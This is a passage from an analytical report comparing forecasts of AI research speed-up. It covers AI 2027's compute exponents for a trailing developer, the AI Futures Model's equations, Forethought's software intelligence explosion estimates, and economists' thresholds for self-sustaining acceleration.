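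AI 2027 comes closest to stating a rule about compute and speed in an appendix on how the United States and China could verify a treaty to stop AI research. It supposes that each country hides a few chips, keeping perhaps 5% of the compute it had before, and expects research there to go "roughly 5% as fast", which would make speed proportional to compute. The rule describes one developer losing most of its chips, and AI 2027 does not apply it to DeepCent, but it gives the same result as the scenario, in which half the chips mean half the speed.

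### How strongly speed would have to depend on compute

The compute exponent measures how much a difference in chips affects research pace:

follower's pace ÷ leader's pace = (follower's compute ÷ leader's compute)^exponent

With an exponent of 1, a developer with half the leader's chips does research half as fast. With an exponent of 0.5, it reaches 71% of the leader's pace, and with an exponent of 0, the chips make no difference.

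Kokotajlo and Lifland never calculate an exponent for DeepCent, but the figure they adjusted from their poll of researchers implies 0.4. DeepCent, with half of OpenBrain's chips, would then run at about 76% of its pace. The table compares this with the exponents that the scenario implies if the whole difference comes from a 2:1 compute gap:

| Basis for the estimate | Compute exponent | Pace with half the leader's compute |
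|---|---|---|
| Poll, median answer: a tenth of the compute gives 60% of the speed | 0.2 | 86% |
| Poll, after the authors lowered 60% to 40% | 0.4 | 76% |
| Poll, lowest answer: 20% | 0.7 | 62% |
| DeepCent's pace: half of OpenBrain's | 1.0 | 50% |
| DeepCent's multiplier: 10 against 25 | 1.3 | 40% |

Even the respondent who expected the largest slowdown from losing compute implied a smaller effect than the scenario does. Respondents expected gaining compute to have an even smaller effect. The top of the median range in the Twitter poll was a doubling of speed from ten times the compute, which gives an exponent of only 0.3. The polls are informal, but they are the only evidence AI 2027 cites for how compute affects speed.

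The implied exponents change if the compute gap is not 2:1. With the gap of 2.7 from the scenario's footnote, DeepCent's pace implies an exponent of 0.7 and its multiplier implies 0.9. With the gap of 1.7 from Dean's projection for the end of 2027, they imply 1.4 and 1.8. An exponent above 1 means that doubling a project's chips more than doubles its speed. Such an exponent is hard to justify if compute is the only difference, because some of the extra experiments will duplicate what the project would have learned anyway.

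The scenario does not use a consistent exponent to relate compute to multipliers either. In the slowdown ending, a merger gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute, and their multipliers are then 200 and 150, which would imply an exponent of only 0.2. The two projects had AI systems of similar ability two months earlier, so OpenBrain's chip advantage had little time to affect the multipliers.

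The choice of exponent matters for policy. If the White House carried out its plan to give OpenBrain 50% of the world's compute, DeepCent would do research at 20% of OpenBrain's pace with an exponent of 1, but at 53% with an exponent of 0.4, about where the scenario already has it. In the treaty example, a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former compute would do research at 30% of the former speed with an exponent of 0.4, instead of 5% with an exponent of 1, so a treaty that missed some chips would be much less safe.

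### What else could slow DeepCent

The poll's exponent puts DeepCent at 76% of OpenBrain's pace, but the scenario puts it at 50%. One possible reason is that DeepCent's chips are worse in practice than their H100e ratings. In its February 2027 section, AI 2027 describes DeepCent's compute disadvantage as "marginal but important". Besides having half the processing power, DeepCent has to spread its work over more chips, of several kinds, which strains the connections between them. Many of these chips do not run CUDA, Nvidia's standard software, so the training code is more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. DeepCent also has more trouble keeping its chips busy.

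These problems would have to be severe to explain the difference. With an exponent of 0.4, DeepCent would run at half OpenBrain's pace only if it had less than a fifth of OpenBrain's useful compute. Its chips would therefore have to deliver only about 35% as much of their rated performance as OpenBrain's do. AI 2027 does not expect problems this severe. It considers them mostly a matter of effort and testing, which suits the newly stolen Agent-2, and estimates that within about a month DeepCent would use its chips almost as well as American companies use theirs. By August, chip quality should explain little of the difference. American cyberattacks should also explain little, since those that follow the theft fail to do serious damage.

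A better explanation is that having less compute also leaves DeepCent with fewer AI researchers. The poll asked people how they would fare with less compute but the same number of researchers. Once AI systems do most of the research, a developer with half the chips can run only half as many AI researchers if it divides its compute in the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times as many AI workers would make research about three times as fast, so halving their number would cut the pace to about 80%. Combined with the 76% from having fewer experiments, this puts DeepCent at about 61% of OpenBrain's pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the speedup from extra workers, 1.5 to 6 times, gives between 70% and 53%. If OpenBrain has 2.7 times DeepCent's compute instead of twice as much, the central estimate falls to 49%, which matches the scenario.

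DeepCent could avoid some of this loss. Dean expects the leader to use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, so DeepCent could run as many by using 12% of its own. If it took the extra 6% from experiments, its pace would be about 69% of OpenBrain's. Dean also expects serving customers to take up 18% of the leader's chips in that quarter. A state project might serve fewer customers and use the freed chips for research. Dean does not estimate how DeepCent would divide its compute.

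AI 2027 argues that compute should matter more as AI takes over research. In its slowdown ending, brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model, but that advantage disappears when AI does all the research on both sides. An exponent estimated from poll answers could therefore be too low for August 2027. The argument supports a higher exponent but not any particular value.

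On the common baseline, DeepCent's weaker AI alone would limit it to 40% of OpenBrain's pace. Its shortage of chips, with an exponent of 0.4, reduces that to 76% of 40%, or about 30%. Comparing each developer with its own pace without AI gives the same result if their human staff are equally good, since DeepCent would then go 76% as fast as OpenBrain without AI and get 40% as much help from it. The scenario's figure of 50% is therefore too low for the chip gap alone, according to the poll, but too high for the chip gap and the weaker AI together.

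AI 2027 may also be attributing DeepCent's weaker AI mainly to its compute deficit. With fewer chips, DeepCent would have improved Agent-2 more slowly in the months after the theft and ended up with a lower multiplier. That would make sense of the explanation, but it also means that 1.3 is not a proper compute exponent, because it would count the accumulated result of several months of slower research as an effect of the chip shortage on DeepCent's speed in August.

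## The AI Futures Model and its calculated multipliers

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, is a simulation that calculates the multipliers AI 2027 had set by judgment. Users choose parameters for how coders, chips and research taste combine, and these determine the multiplier at each date. The group admits that only some of the parameters are based on data and that the others are guesses. Still, the equations make it possible to see which guesses matter and to work out the effect of having fewer chips.

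### From chips and coders to better software

The model measures AI capability as effective compute, E. This is the training compute a developer would need to match its newest systems using the training methods of a fixed starting date:

E = C_train × S

C_train is the compute the developer uses for training, and S is its software efficiency. If S rises tenfold, the developer can train a model with the same chips that is as good as one that previously needed ten times as many.

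Software improves through research, which begins with coding. The model divides coding into tasks of varying difficulty. AI systems can do a task once E passes a threshold, and the share of tasks they can do follows an S-shaped curve as E grows. The labor on any task i is

G_i = H_i + η_i × C_i

where H_i is human labor, C_i is the compute that runs AI coders on the task, and η_i is the amount of work each unit of that compute does. η_i is zero until AI can do the task, then grows as a power of E. The developer spreads its people and its AI coders over the tasks in the best way, and its total coding labor is

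L = (average of G_i^ρc over all tasks)^(1/ρc)

Because ρc is negative, a surplus of labor on one task makes up poorly for a shortage on another. If AI supplied unlimited labor for half of the tasks, total coding labor would rise only about 2.8-fold, even with the human coders moving to the other half.

Coding labor and experiment compute, C_exp, then produce experiments:

X = [α × (C_exp^ζ)^ρx + (1 − α) × (L^λ)^ρx]^(1/ρx)

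X is the project's experiment throughput, and α sets the relative weight of coding labor and experiment compute. Both inputs have diminishing returns. With λ at 0.5, doubling coding labor makes coding about 1.4 times as fast, and with ζ at 0.65, doubling experiment compute is equivalent to running about 1.6 times as many experiments. The value of ρx implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, so labor and compute can partly replace each other, but the scarcer one eventually limits throughput.

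The last input is research taste, T. The model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median one. An AI's position on this scale rises steadily with each doubling of E. The AI replaces every researcher with worse taste, and T is the average taste of the resulting staff. T therefore grows slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and much faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgment.

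The project's research effort is T × X, and software efficiency grows according to

rate of change of S = S^(1 − β) × T × X

The parameter β makes progress harder as software improves. At its default of 0.315, the project needs 24% more research effort after each doubling of S to keep improving at the same percentage rate. The higher S raises E, which automates more coding tasks and improves the AI's taste, and the loop repeats.

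| Parameter | What it controls | Default or median, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ρc | Substitution between coding tasks | −2 |
| λ | Returns to more coding labor | 0.5 |
| ζ | Returns to more experiment compute | 0.65 |
| ρx | Substitution between coding labor and experiment compute | −0.155 |
| Top researcher's taste | Compared with the median researcher's | 3.7 |
| m | Doublings of AI research taste for each doubling of E | 0.248 |
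| β | How fast new ideas become harder to find | 0.315 |

At any given moment S is the same with and without AI, so the term containing it cancels out of the multiplier:

multiplier = (T with AI ÷ T without) × (X with AI ÷ X without)

In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labor is worth more to a project that has plenty of chips for experiments, so a developer with fewer chips gets a somewhat lower multiplier even from the same AI. In METR's simpler model, compute cancels out.

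### What the multiplier comes to

With Lifland's December parameters, the model calculates that AI made software research only 1.1 times as fast at the time, well below the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026. The AI Futures Project has written more about coding than about research as a whole. Its second update of 2026 estimates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates 2 and treats 1.04 as close to a lower bound, because METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that METR thinks was biased downward. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4, but Kokotajlo suspects that employees overestimate their own speedup.

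In the model's median case, coding uplift reaches 32 when the Automated Coder arrives. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to be very fast and cheap. Kokotajlo would put the uplift at 20, because the model ignores that companies can also use AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

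This report uses the equations to make its own rough conversion from coding uplift to a research multiplier. The conversion also requires an estimate of how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labor. The AI Futures Model's 90% interval for this speedup is 2 to 201, and the table uses the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 20. The table also uses Lifland's latest figure of 4 for the taste of a top researcher compared with a median one.

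| Milestone | AI 2027's judged multiplier | Implied by the equations | Implied with unlimited coding labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, with a coding uplift of 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.3 | |
| Automated Coder, with a coding uplift of 32 | 5 (superhuman coder) | 2 to 3 | 20 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, coding uplift still 32 | 25 | 7 to 11 | 70 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, coding uplift still 32 | 250 | 100 to 170 | 1,200 |

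The lower figure in each range is calculated by treating coding uplift as an increase in the amount of labor, so λ shrinks the uplift, and the higher figure by treating it as an increase in speed. For the Automated Coder, the full interval from 2 to 201 gives multipliers between 1.2 and 5.5. AI 2027's judgment that free coding makes research five times as fast is therefore near the top of what its authors now consider plausible. The old figures of 25 and 250 fall between the last two columns, so the new equations do not rule them out. In the final row, a factor of about 58 comes from taste alone. That is probably too high, since the model also caps taste, but coding uplift would exceed 32 by then, which would raise the multiplier.

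### Why the authors now expect a slower takeoff

In the 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, even with a fixed stock of chips. In the new model, if compute is fixed and only taste improves, progress accelerates only if m is greater than β, because each doubling of S multiplies research effort by 2^m and the effort needed for the next doubling by 2^β. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. At the median values this factor is 1.2, so progress slows down.

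The uncertainty is wide. In the December simulations, successive doublings got faster in 38% of runs, and 17% accelerated at least as much as AI 2027's forecast did. The authors attribute most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI systems gain taste, which they based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. That is better evidence than eight people's impressions of their colleagues, but using it assumes that taste behaves like the skills researchers have already measured.

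The new model also lets compute grow during takeoff, which makes extremely slow takeoffs less likely too, because a project can keep progressing on new chips after its software feedback fades. The median run with Lifland's settings still takes about five years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. His own estimate is two years and Kokotajlo's is one and a half. Lifland expects AI to speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, none of which the model covers. He also thinks a company with vast amounts of AI labor would turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

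The second 2026 update made two revisions with opposite effects on takeoff speed. First, the model now simulates the leader's training run, because a better algorithm does not improve an AI until the developer trains a system with it. This lengthens takeoff somewhat and reduces the chance of a very fast one. The second revision reflects early results from P-Zero Research, which suggested that AI is gaining taste faster than Lifland had thought. Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks where the group could check the answers.

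The three forecasters now use different taste parameters. Lifland raised his setting for how fast AI taste rises from 2.1 to 2.3, and his setting for how much better the top researcher is from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo uses 3 and 4 for these settings, and their colleague Brendan Halstead uses 2.69 and 4.35. If m scales with these numbers and nothing else changes, each doubling of taste would take about 7% longer than the last for Lifland, but about 11% less time for Kokotajlo and 8% less for Halstead. On this calculation, which the forecasters did not publish, Kokotajlo and Halstead would expect taste alone to sustain an accelerating takeoff until taste approached its limits.

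### Objections to the model

The strongest published criticism concerns how the model predicts when coding will be fully automated. The model originally relied on METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete half the time. METR pointed out that changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, and that direct measures such as uplift would give much narrower estimates.

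The model's developers replied that they used time horizons only to find the effective compute at which coding becomes fully automated, and that other methods could estimate it. The second 2026 update added two, based on coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. All three methods produced nearly the same date, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence. The agreement may partly reflect the developers' expectations, since they acknowledge that they could have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views, and Lifland had seen results from a simpler uplift model before choosing his parameters.

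A critic also noticed that changing the time-horizon parameter altered the length of takeoff, which should not happen if the parameter only sets a starting point. One setting gave a takeoff of 2.7 years and another more than four. A developer tested this by delaying the Automated Coder in other ways and got takeoffs of about the same length whenever the starting date was the same. He concluded that later takeoffs are slower mainly because compute is growing more slowly by then.

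METR's own model omits many of these parameters, but METR does not use it to forecast takeoff. The model treats coding and taste as one skill, so it cannot represent a period after coding is automated when AI's superhuman taste speeds up research. METR accepts that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if such taste made research far more efficient.

Several objections bear directly on what chips are worth:

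- The model gives training, experiments and AI coders fixed shares of a project's compute, when a real company would move chips to wherever they helped most. The developers agreed that this was a weakness, but expected it to matter less than other parts of the model. They also found it hard to define the best division. A company that wanted the best possible model at the end of the year would spend everything on experiments first and everything on training later, which no company does.
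- The equation for experiment throughput rests on guesses about what people would do with ten times the compute or unlimited coders. Superhuman researchers might learn to run much cheaper experiments, so a shortage of chips would hurt them less.
- Taste may not be a general skill that rises with E. One critic describes it as knowledge built up by watching experiments, which goes out of date as research moves on. If so, a developer that runs fewer experiments would also acquire taste more slowly, and a shortage of chips would matter more than the model implies.
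- Extending human differences in taste to AI may be wrong. The superintelligent AI researcher is about nine standard deviations above the median person, and nobody knows whether its ideas would be 50 times as good. Lifland cites a survey of 12 people in which taste rose about as steeply near the top of the human range as across its upper half, which gives no information about what happens beyond it.

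### Applying the equations to a follower

The model describes only the leading developer. To represent a follower, a user would enter the follower's compute, compute growth and human staff, along with a lower starting value for S. The curves that link E to automation and taste could stay the same, since they describe AI systems rather than companies. The equations have no term for copying the leader's methods or weights, so the user would have to add any copying by hand.

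The AI Futures Project's posts on the model do not report paired runs for a leading and a trailing developer. The closest thing is the simulated training run, which the group added partly to predict the effect of policies that take compute away from AI development. In its second 2026 update, the group puts Chinese developers about seven months behind the American frontier, close to the six months in the scenario. It did not grade its forecast of DeepCent's compute because it had too little data about the largest Chinese company's chips.

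One can apply the equations to two developers at a single moment without running a simulation. Suppose AI does all the research for both, and they have equally good software and divide their chips in the same way. The follower's smaller stock of chips then slows it in two ways. First, it runs fewer experiments and fewer AI coders, which gives a compute exponent between λ and ζ, or 0.5 to 0.65. The exponent would be near the top of that range during takeoff, when coding labor is abundant. Second, the follower has less compute for training, so its AI has worse taste, which adds m, or about 0.25, to the exponent. The total is 0.75 to 0.9.

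| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Follower's pace if it has an equally capable AI | Follower's pace if it trains its own AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64–71% | 54–60% |
| 2.7 | 52–61% | 41–48% |
| 5 | 35–45% | 24–30% |

These results come from applying the equations twice with December's median values, and the authors have not endorsed them. They are much closer to AI 2027's judgment than the poll's result is. With half of OpenBrain's chips, DeepCent would reach 54–60% of OpenBrain's pace, against 50% in the scenario and 76% with the exponent of 0.4 that the authors derived from their poll. The calculation also supports the scenario's argument that compute matters more as AI takes over research. With today's mix of coders and chips, and the same midpoint of 20 as before, the equations give an exponent of about 0.4. This agrees with the poll but does not independently confirm it, because one of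 the model's inputs is an estimate of how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow research.

The table leaves out two opposing effects of being behind in software. The follower has easier ideas left to find, but its AI has worse research taste. With December's median values, these almost cancel, and a follower with half the leader's software efficiency would go about 5% faster. With Kokotajlo's taste parameters, it would go about 4% slower. The condition for a self-sustaining takeoff, m greater than β, therefore also determines whether falling behind in software makes a follower fall behind faster.

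### Hidden rivals in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement gives no research speeds for rival projects. Under such an agreement, the most important rival is a secret project, whose speed depends on how many chips a government could hide.

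Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors would monitor data centers and chip factories until each side could be confident of tracking at least 98.5% of the other's chips. A secret project would then have at most 1.5% of its country's chips. AI 2027's treaty appendix treats research speed as proportional to compute, so the project would move at about 1.5% of the speed that all the country's chips would allow. The model's equations give 7–12% if the project starts with a copy of the best available AI, and 2–4% if it has to train its own. These estimates extend the equations far beyond the tenfold changes in compute that researchers were asked about, but they suggest that hiding model weights could matter more than hiding a few extra chips.

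Critics of the plan worry more about algorithmic progress than about chips, because if researchers found a vastly more efficient way to train AI, even a small hidden cluster might be enough to build a superhuman system. Defenders reply that the plan also includes substantial measures to slow algorithmic progress. The disagreement is about S, the model's term for software efficiency, because a large enough rise in S would offset almost any limit on compute.

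## The Forethought view of research feedback on fixed hardware

The argument over Plan A depended on how far better software can make up for missing chips. Forethought's researchers study an extreme case, asking how fast AI would improve if the number of chips stopped growing on the day AI took over AI research.

Their method began with Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured progress in effective compute, as the AI Futures Model later did. In his simulation, AI can do more of the world's cognitive work as effective compute rises, and this automation speeds up research on both software and chips. His median estimate was about three years between AI that could do a fifth of that work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. The simulation follows the world's most capable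 AI and has no competing developers. It also lets spending on chips rise throughout, so its main result combines the effects of software and hardware.

### Why software could speed up its own improvement

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed. They use "software" to mean every source of AI progress other than chips, such as better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using a finished model. They imagine AI that can do everything an AI company's researchers do. Each software improvement then lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who make the next improvement. If this loop keeps speeding up progress on the same chips, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

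The loop could also fade, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether it does depends on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of software takes about 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so the same chips do twice as much research per day, and the next doubling takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, but the AI researchers are only twice as productive, so it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster when r is above 1.

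In the table, the first doubling takes 30 days. Apart from 1, the values of r are the bottom, middle and top of the range Forethought considers plausible.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 85 days | 240 days | 679 days | about 1,500 years |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 27 days | 24 days | 21 days | 188 days |
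| 3.6 | 18 days | 11 days | 7 days | 76 days |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, so the range for r includes both a thousandfold gain in under three months and a feedback loop that practically stops after a few years.

The AI Futures Model's formula for research taste has the same form, with m/β in place of r. The model's median values from December 2025 correspond to an r of about 0.8, and Kokotajlo's later settings to about 1.2, the middle of Forethought's range. The comparison is rough because m/β reflects only the AI's taste, while r also includes the effect of the extra copies that better software lets a developer run.

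Eth and Davidson consider whether the loop might be slowed, even if r is high, because training a new model from scratch takes months and testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute. They point out that a developer can improve a system without retraining it, for example by reducing the compute it needs to run, and that better algorithms allow shorter training runs. Davidson also disputes that a fixed supply of experiment compute would stop the acceleration early.

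### The estimates and what they add up to

Davidson and Thomas Houlden quantify the argument in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each 30 times as fast. AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher has the same number and speed of copies, but every copy is as good as the best human.

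The first of their three inputs is the initial speedup, which is how much faster software improves as soon as the company has this AI. They use a range of 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8. AI 2027's multiplier of 25 is near the top of this range, but it would be about 10 without the adjustment for better researchers.

Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it starts above 1 in about 58% of cases. The comparable figure in the AI Futures Model's December simulations was 38%.

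The last input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which Forethought puts at 6 to 16 more factors of ten. It bases this partly on how much computation a human brain needs to learn. In the model, r falls as software approaches its limits, so any acceleration eventually ends.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the software loop compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. They measure this in years of overall progress at the recent rate, half of which came from extra compute. Three years of overall progress therefore require six years of software progress when software is the only source of improvement. Their middle value for the initial speedup, a factor of eight, is enough to reach this even if the pace stays constant, because a year at that pace produces eight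 years of software progress, or four years of overall progress.

Fitting ten years of AI progress into one year is much harder, since it takes 20 years of software progress. The initial speedup would have to be very large, or r would have to stay well above 1. The limits on software efficiency also begin to matter, because if efficiency normally triples every year, 20 years of progress would improve it by more than nine factors of ten, which is beyond the low end of Forethought's range for those limits.

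Forethought says that its results depend heavily on guesswork. Its probabilities assume that AI has fully automated the research and don't estimate when that will happen, so they are hard to compare with ordinary forecasts. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Those answers include the chance that AI doesn't automate research by then.

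### What the model implies for a developer that starts later

Davidson, Eth and Houlden model a single project. Forethought's main statement about rivals is *Three types of intelligence explosion*, in which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare feedback through software alone, feedback that also improves chip technology, and full-stack feedback, where AI expands chip production as well. They expect a software explosion, with chips fixed, to concentrate power in one country or company, because it needs only the data centers a developer already has. They expect a full-stack explosion to spread power over many countries and industries. It would probably start more gradually, and it could happen even if the software feedback fades.

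Davidson makes a related argument about national economies in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If growth gets faster as an economy gets larger, a country that starts ahead can keep increasing its share of world output.

None of these works simulates a leader and a follower in AI research, but one can run the model once for each. Suppose two developers have the same chips and the same r, and neither copies from the other. The follower automates its research 30 days after the leader, and each developer's first doubling of software takes 30 days. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's.

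| r | 30 days after the leader starts | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

The follower stays 30 days behind in every cell. When r is above 1, the software gap still grows, because better software improves faster and the leader has the better software on any given date. After six months at r = 1.2, the leader could run about five times as many equally good AI researchers as the follower on identical chips. When r is below 1, the leader slows down first and the follower closes most of the gap.

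Higher values of r widen the gap very quickly. With r = 2, the leader's software would be seven times as good as the follower's after 84 days, and the formula gives infinitely good software on day 102. That is impossible, so limits on software would have to slow progress before then. The leader would reach those limits first, its r would fall, and the follower would catch up. A lead that comes only from starting earlier is therefore temporary in this model, although it might last long enough for the leader to do something decisive with it.

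This assumes that the leader and follower have the same number of chips. A follower with fewer chips would take longer for each doubling and would also fall further behind in time, by an amount that depends on the compute exponent.

### How well anyone knows r

Researchers estimate r from past growth rates. If software efficiency and research inputs have both grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI applied similar methods to several areas of software. They estimated r at a little below 1 for a chess program and somewhat above 1 for computer vision.

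For language models, data on both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs are limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. The paper also lists growth of two- to threefold a year in staff at the leading companies and 3.3-fold in the world's stock of AI chips. If research inputs only doubled, the return would be about 1.6, and if they grew 3.3-fold, it would be 0.9. Headcounts include many employees who are not researchers, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI for their own research.

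A second difficulty is specific to Forethought's question, because only research labor grows in a software intelligence explosion. Companies have historically added researchers and experiment compute in the same years, so past progress reflects both. If the extra chips contributed much to that progress, an r calculated from labor alone is too high for a project with fixed chips.

### Whether the loop is strong enough today

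Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists of whom two work at METR, start from the same kind of mathematics. Their general condition for acceleration comes from a 2026 paper by Davidson, Houlden and two other economists, one of whom, Basil Halperin, is also among the nine. They ask whether AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration. Three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

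returns to research × growth in research effort from more capable AI × growth in AI capability from better algorithms

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The first quantity is about 1, as above. The third is about 6.5, based on past models, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition then holds if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

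To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4x. The two models are 16 points apart, so this is about 9% per point, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

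The 9% is probably too high. Like Kokotajlo, the authors think the staff overestimated their speedup. The speedup also applied to human tasks, not to all of research, and the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If AI had doubled their speed, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding, the figure would be about 4%.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Estimates in the paper range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Only the threefold row below is the paper's own calibration. The other rows apply the paper's formula to the remaining estimates, with research inputs still growing threefold a year.

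| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software | 2.1 | 7% |

Under Ho's 2026 estimate, the highest of the five, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The other four support the authors' conclusion.

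The finding describes AI that does part of the research, whereas Forethought's scenario starts when AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency currently makes research about 50% more productive. Forethought assumes that after full automation, doubling software doubles the research effort. With returns of exactly 1, that would put the project at the threshold for an explosion. A weak feedback loop in 2026 is therefore compatible with an explosion later. The two groups' estimates of the returns to research, 1 and 1.2, are close. The remaining dispute is whether research effort will ever rise in proportion to software while the chips stay fixed.

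The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. In a hypothetical case where the speedup had reached 2 with four points remaining and then doubled again, those last four points would have been worth about 17% each, above the threshold. There are signs that AI's contribution is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by its AI and by its researchers, Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for 2025 models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, also finds that an AI system can cross it before any acceleration is visible. Fast progress alone does not prove that the threshold has been crossed, since it can have other causes.

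When the paper first came out in July, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration a loose first draft. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but found overwhelming evidence for none of them and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Like Forethought, they think such an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between companies into large differences in what their AI can do, and so in power. They also describe a loop that a model with fixed hardware leaves out, in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. This already happens at individual companies, and it would turn an early lead in software into a lead in compute.

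### Ways the acceleration could stop

One reason to expect a short acceleration is that AI may help with only some kinds of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to orchard robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest to people. An agent may improve an algorithm quickly at first, then gain almost nothing from further effort. On this view, a surge of progress after automation is weak evidence about r.

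Progress can also stall when AI improves one part of a system and not another. If two steps of training each use half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The developer that automated first would still gain an advantage, but the follower could get the same one-time gain later, and the gap would close.

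The paper's appendix raises a more basic problem for the claim that progress can continue on fixed hardware. Past algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones. The appendix illustrates this with an extreme case in which better algorithms can raise a developer's effective compute only up to the square of its training compute, and going past that limit requires more chips. Once two developers had both reached their limits, a follower with half the leader's training compute would have a quarter of the leader's effective compute, however good its algorithms were. The gap between them would then depend on their chips and no longer on when each had automated its research. Real algorithms are probably less dependent on scale than this, but any such dependence makes the follower's chips matter more than Forethought's model implies.

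## The view that experiment compute limits every developer

Forethought's scenario of rapid progress assumes that research labor can keep improving software while the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett rejected that assumption in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. In their view, a large influx of AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish, and progress would again depend on getting more chips.

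Epoch AI's researchers do not all agree with this view. Anson Ho, who writes for its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, leans towards Erdil and Barnett's conclusion but sees plenty of room for disagreement. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, thinks the limit could instead come from the difficulty of dividing work among millions of AI researchers and recombining the results.

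### Why better ideas need more chips

Erdil and Barnett accept that a software-only acceleration would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to progress, but they think experiments matter too. Their main evidence is that, of the software fields Epoch had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. They concede that this shows only that experiments help, not how well researchers could manage without them.

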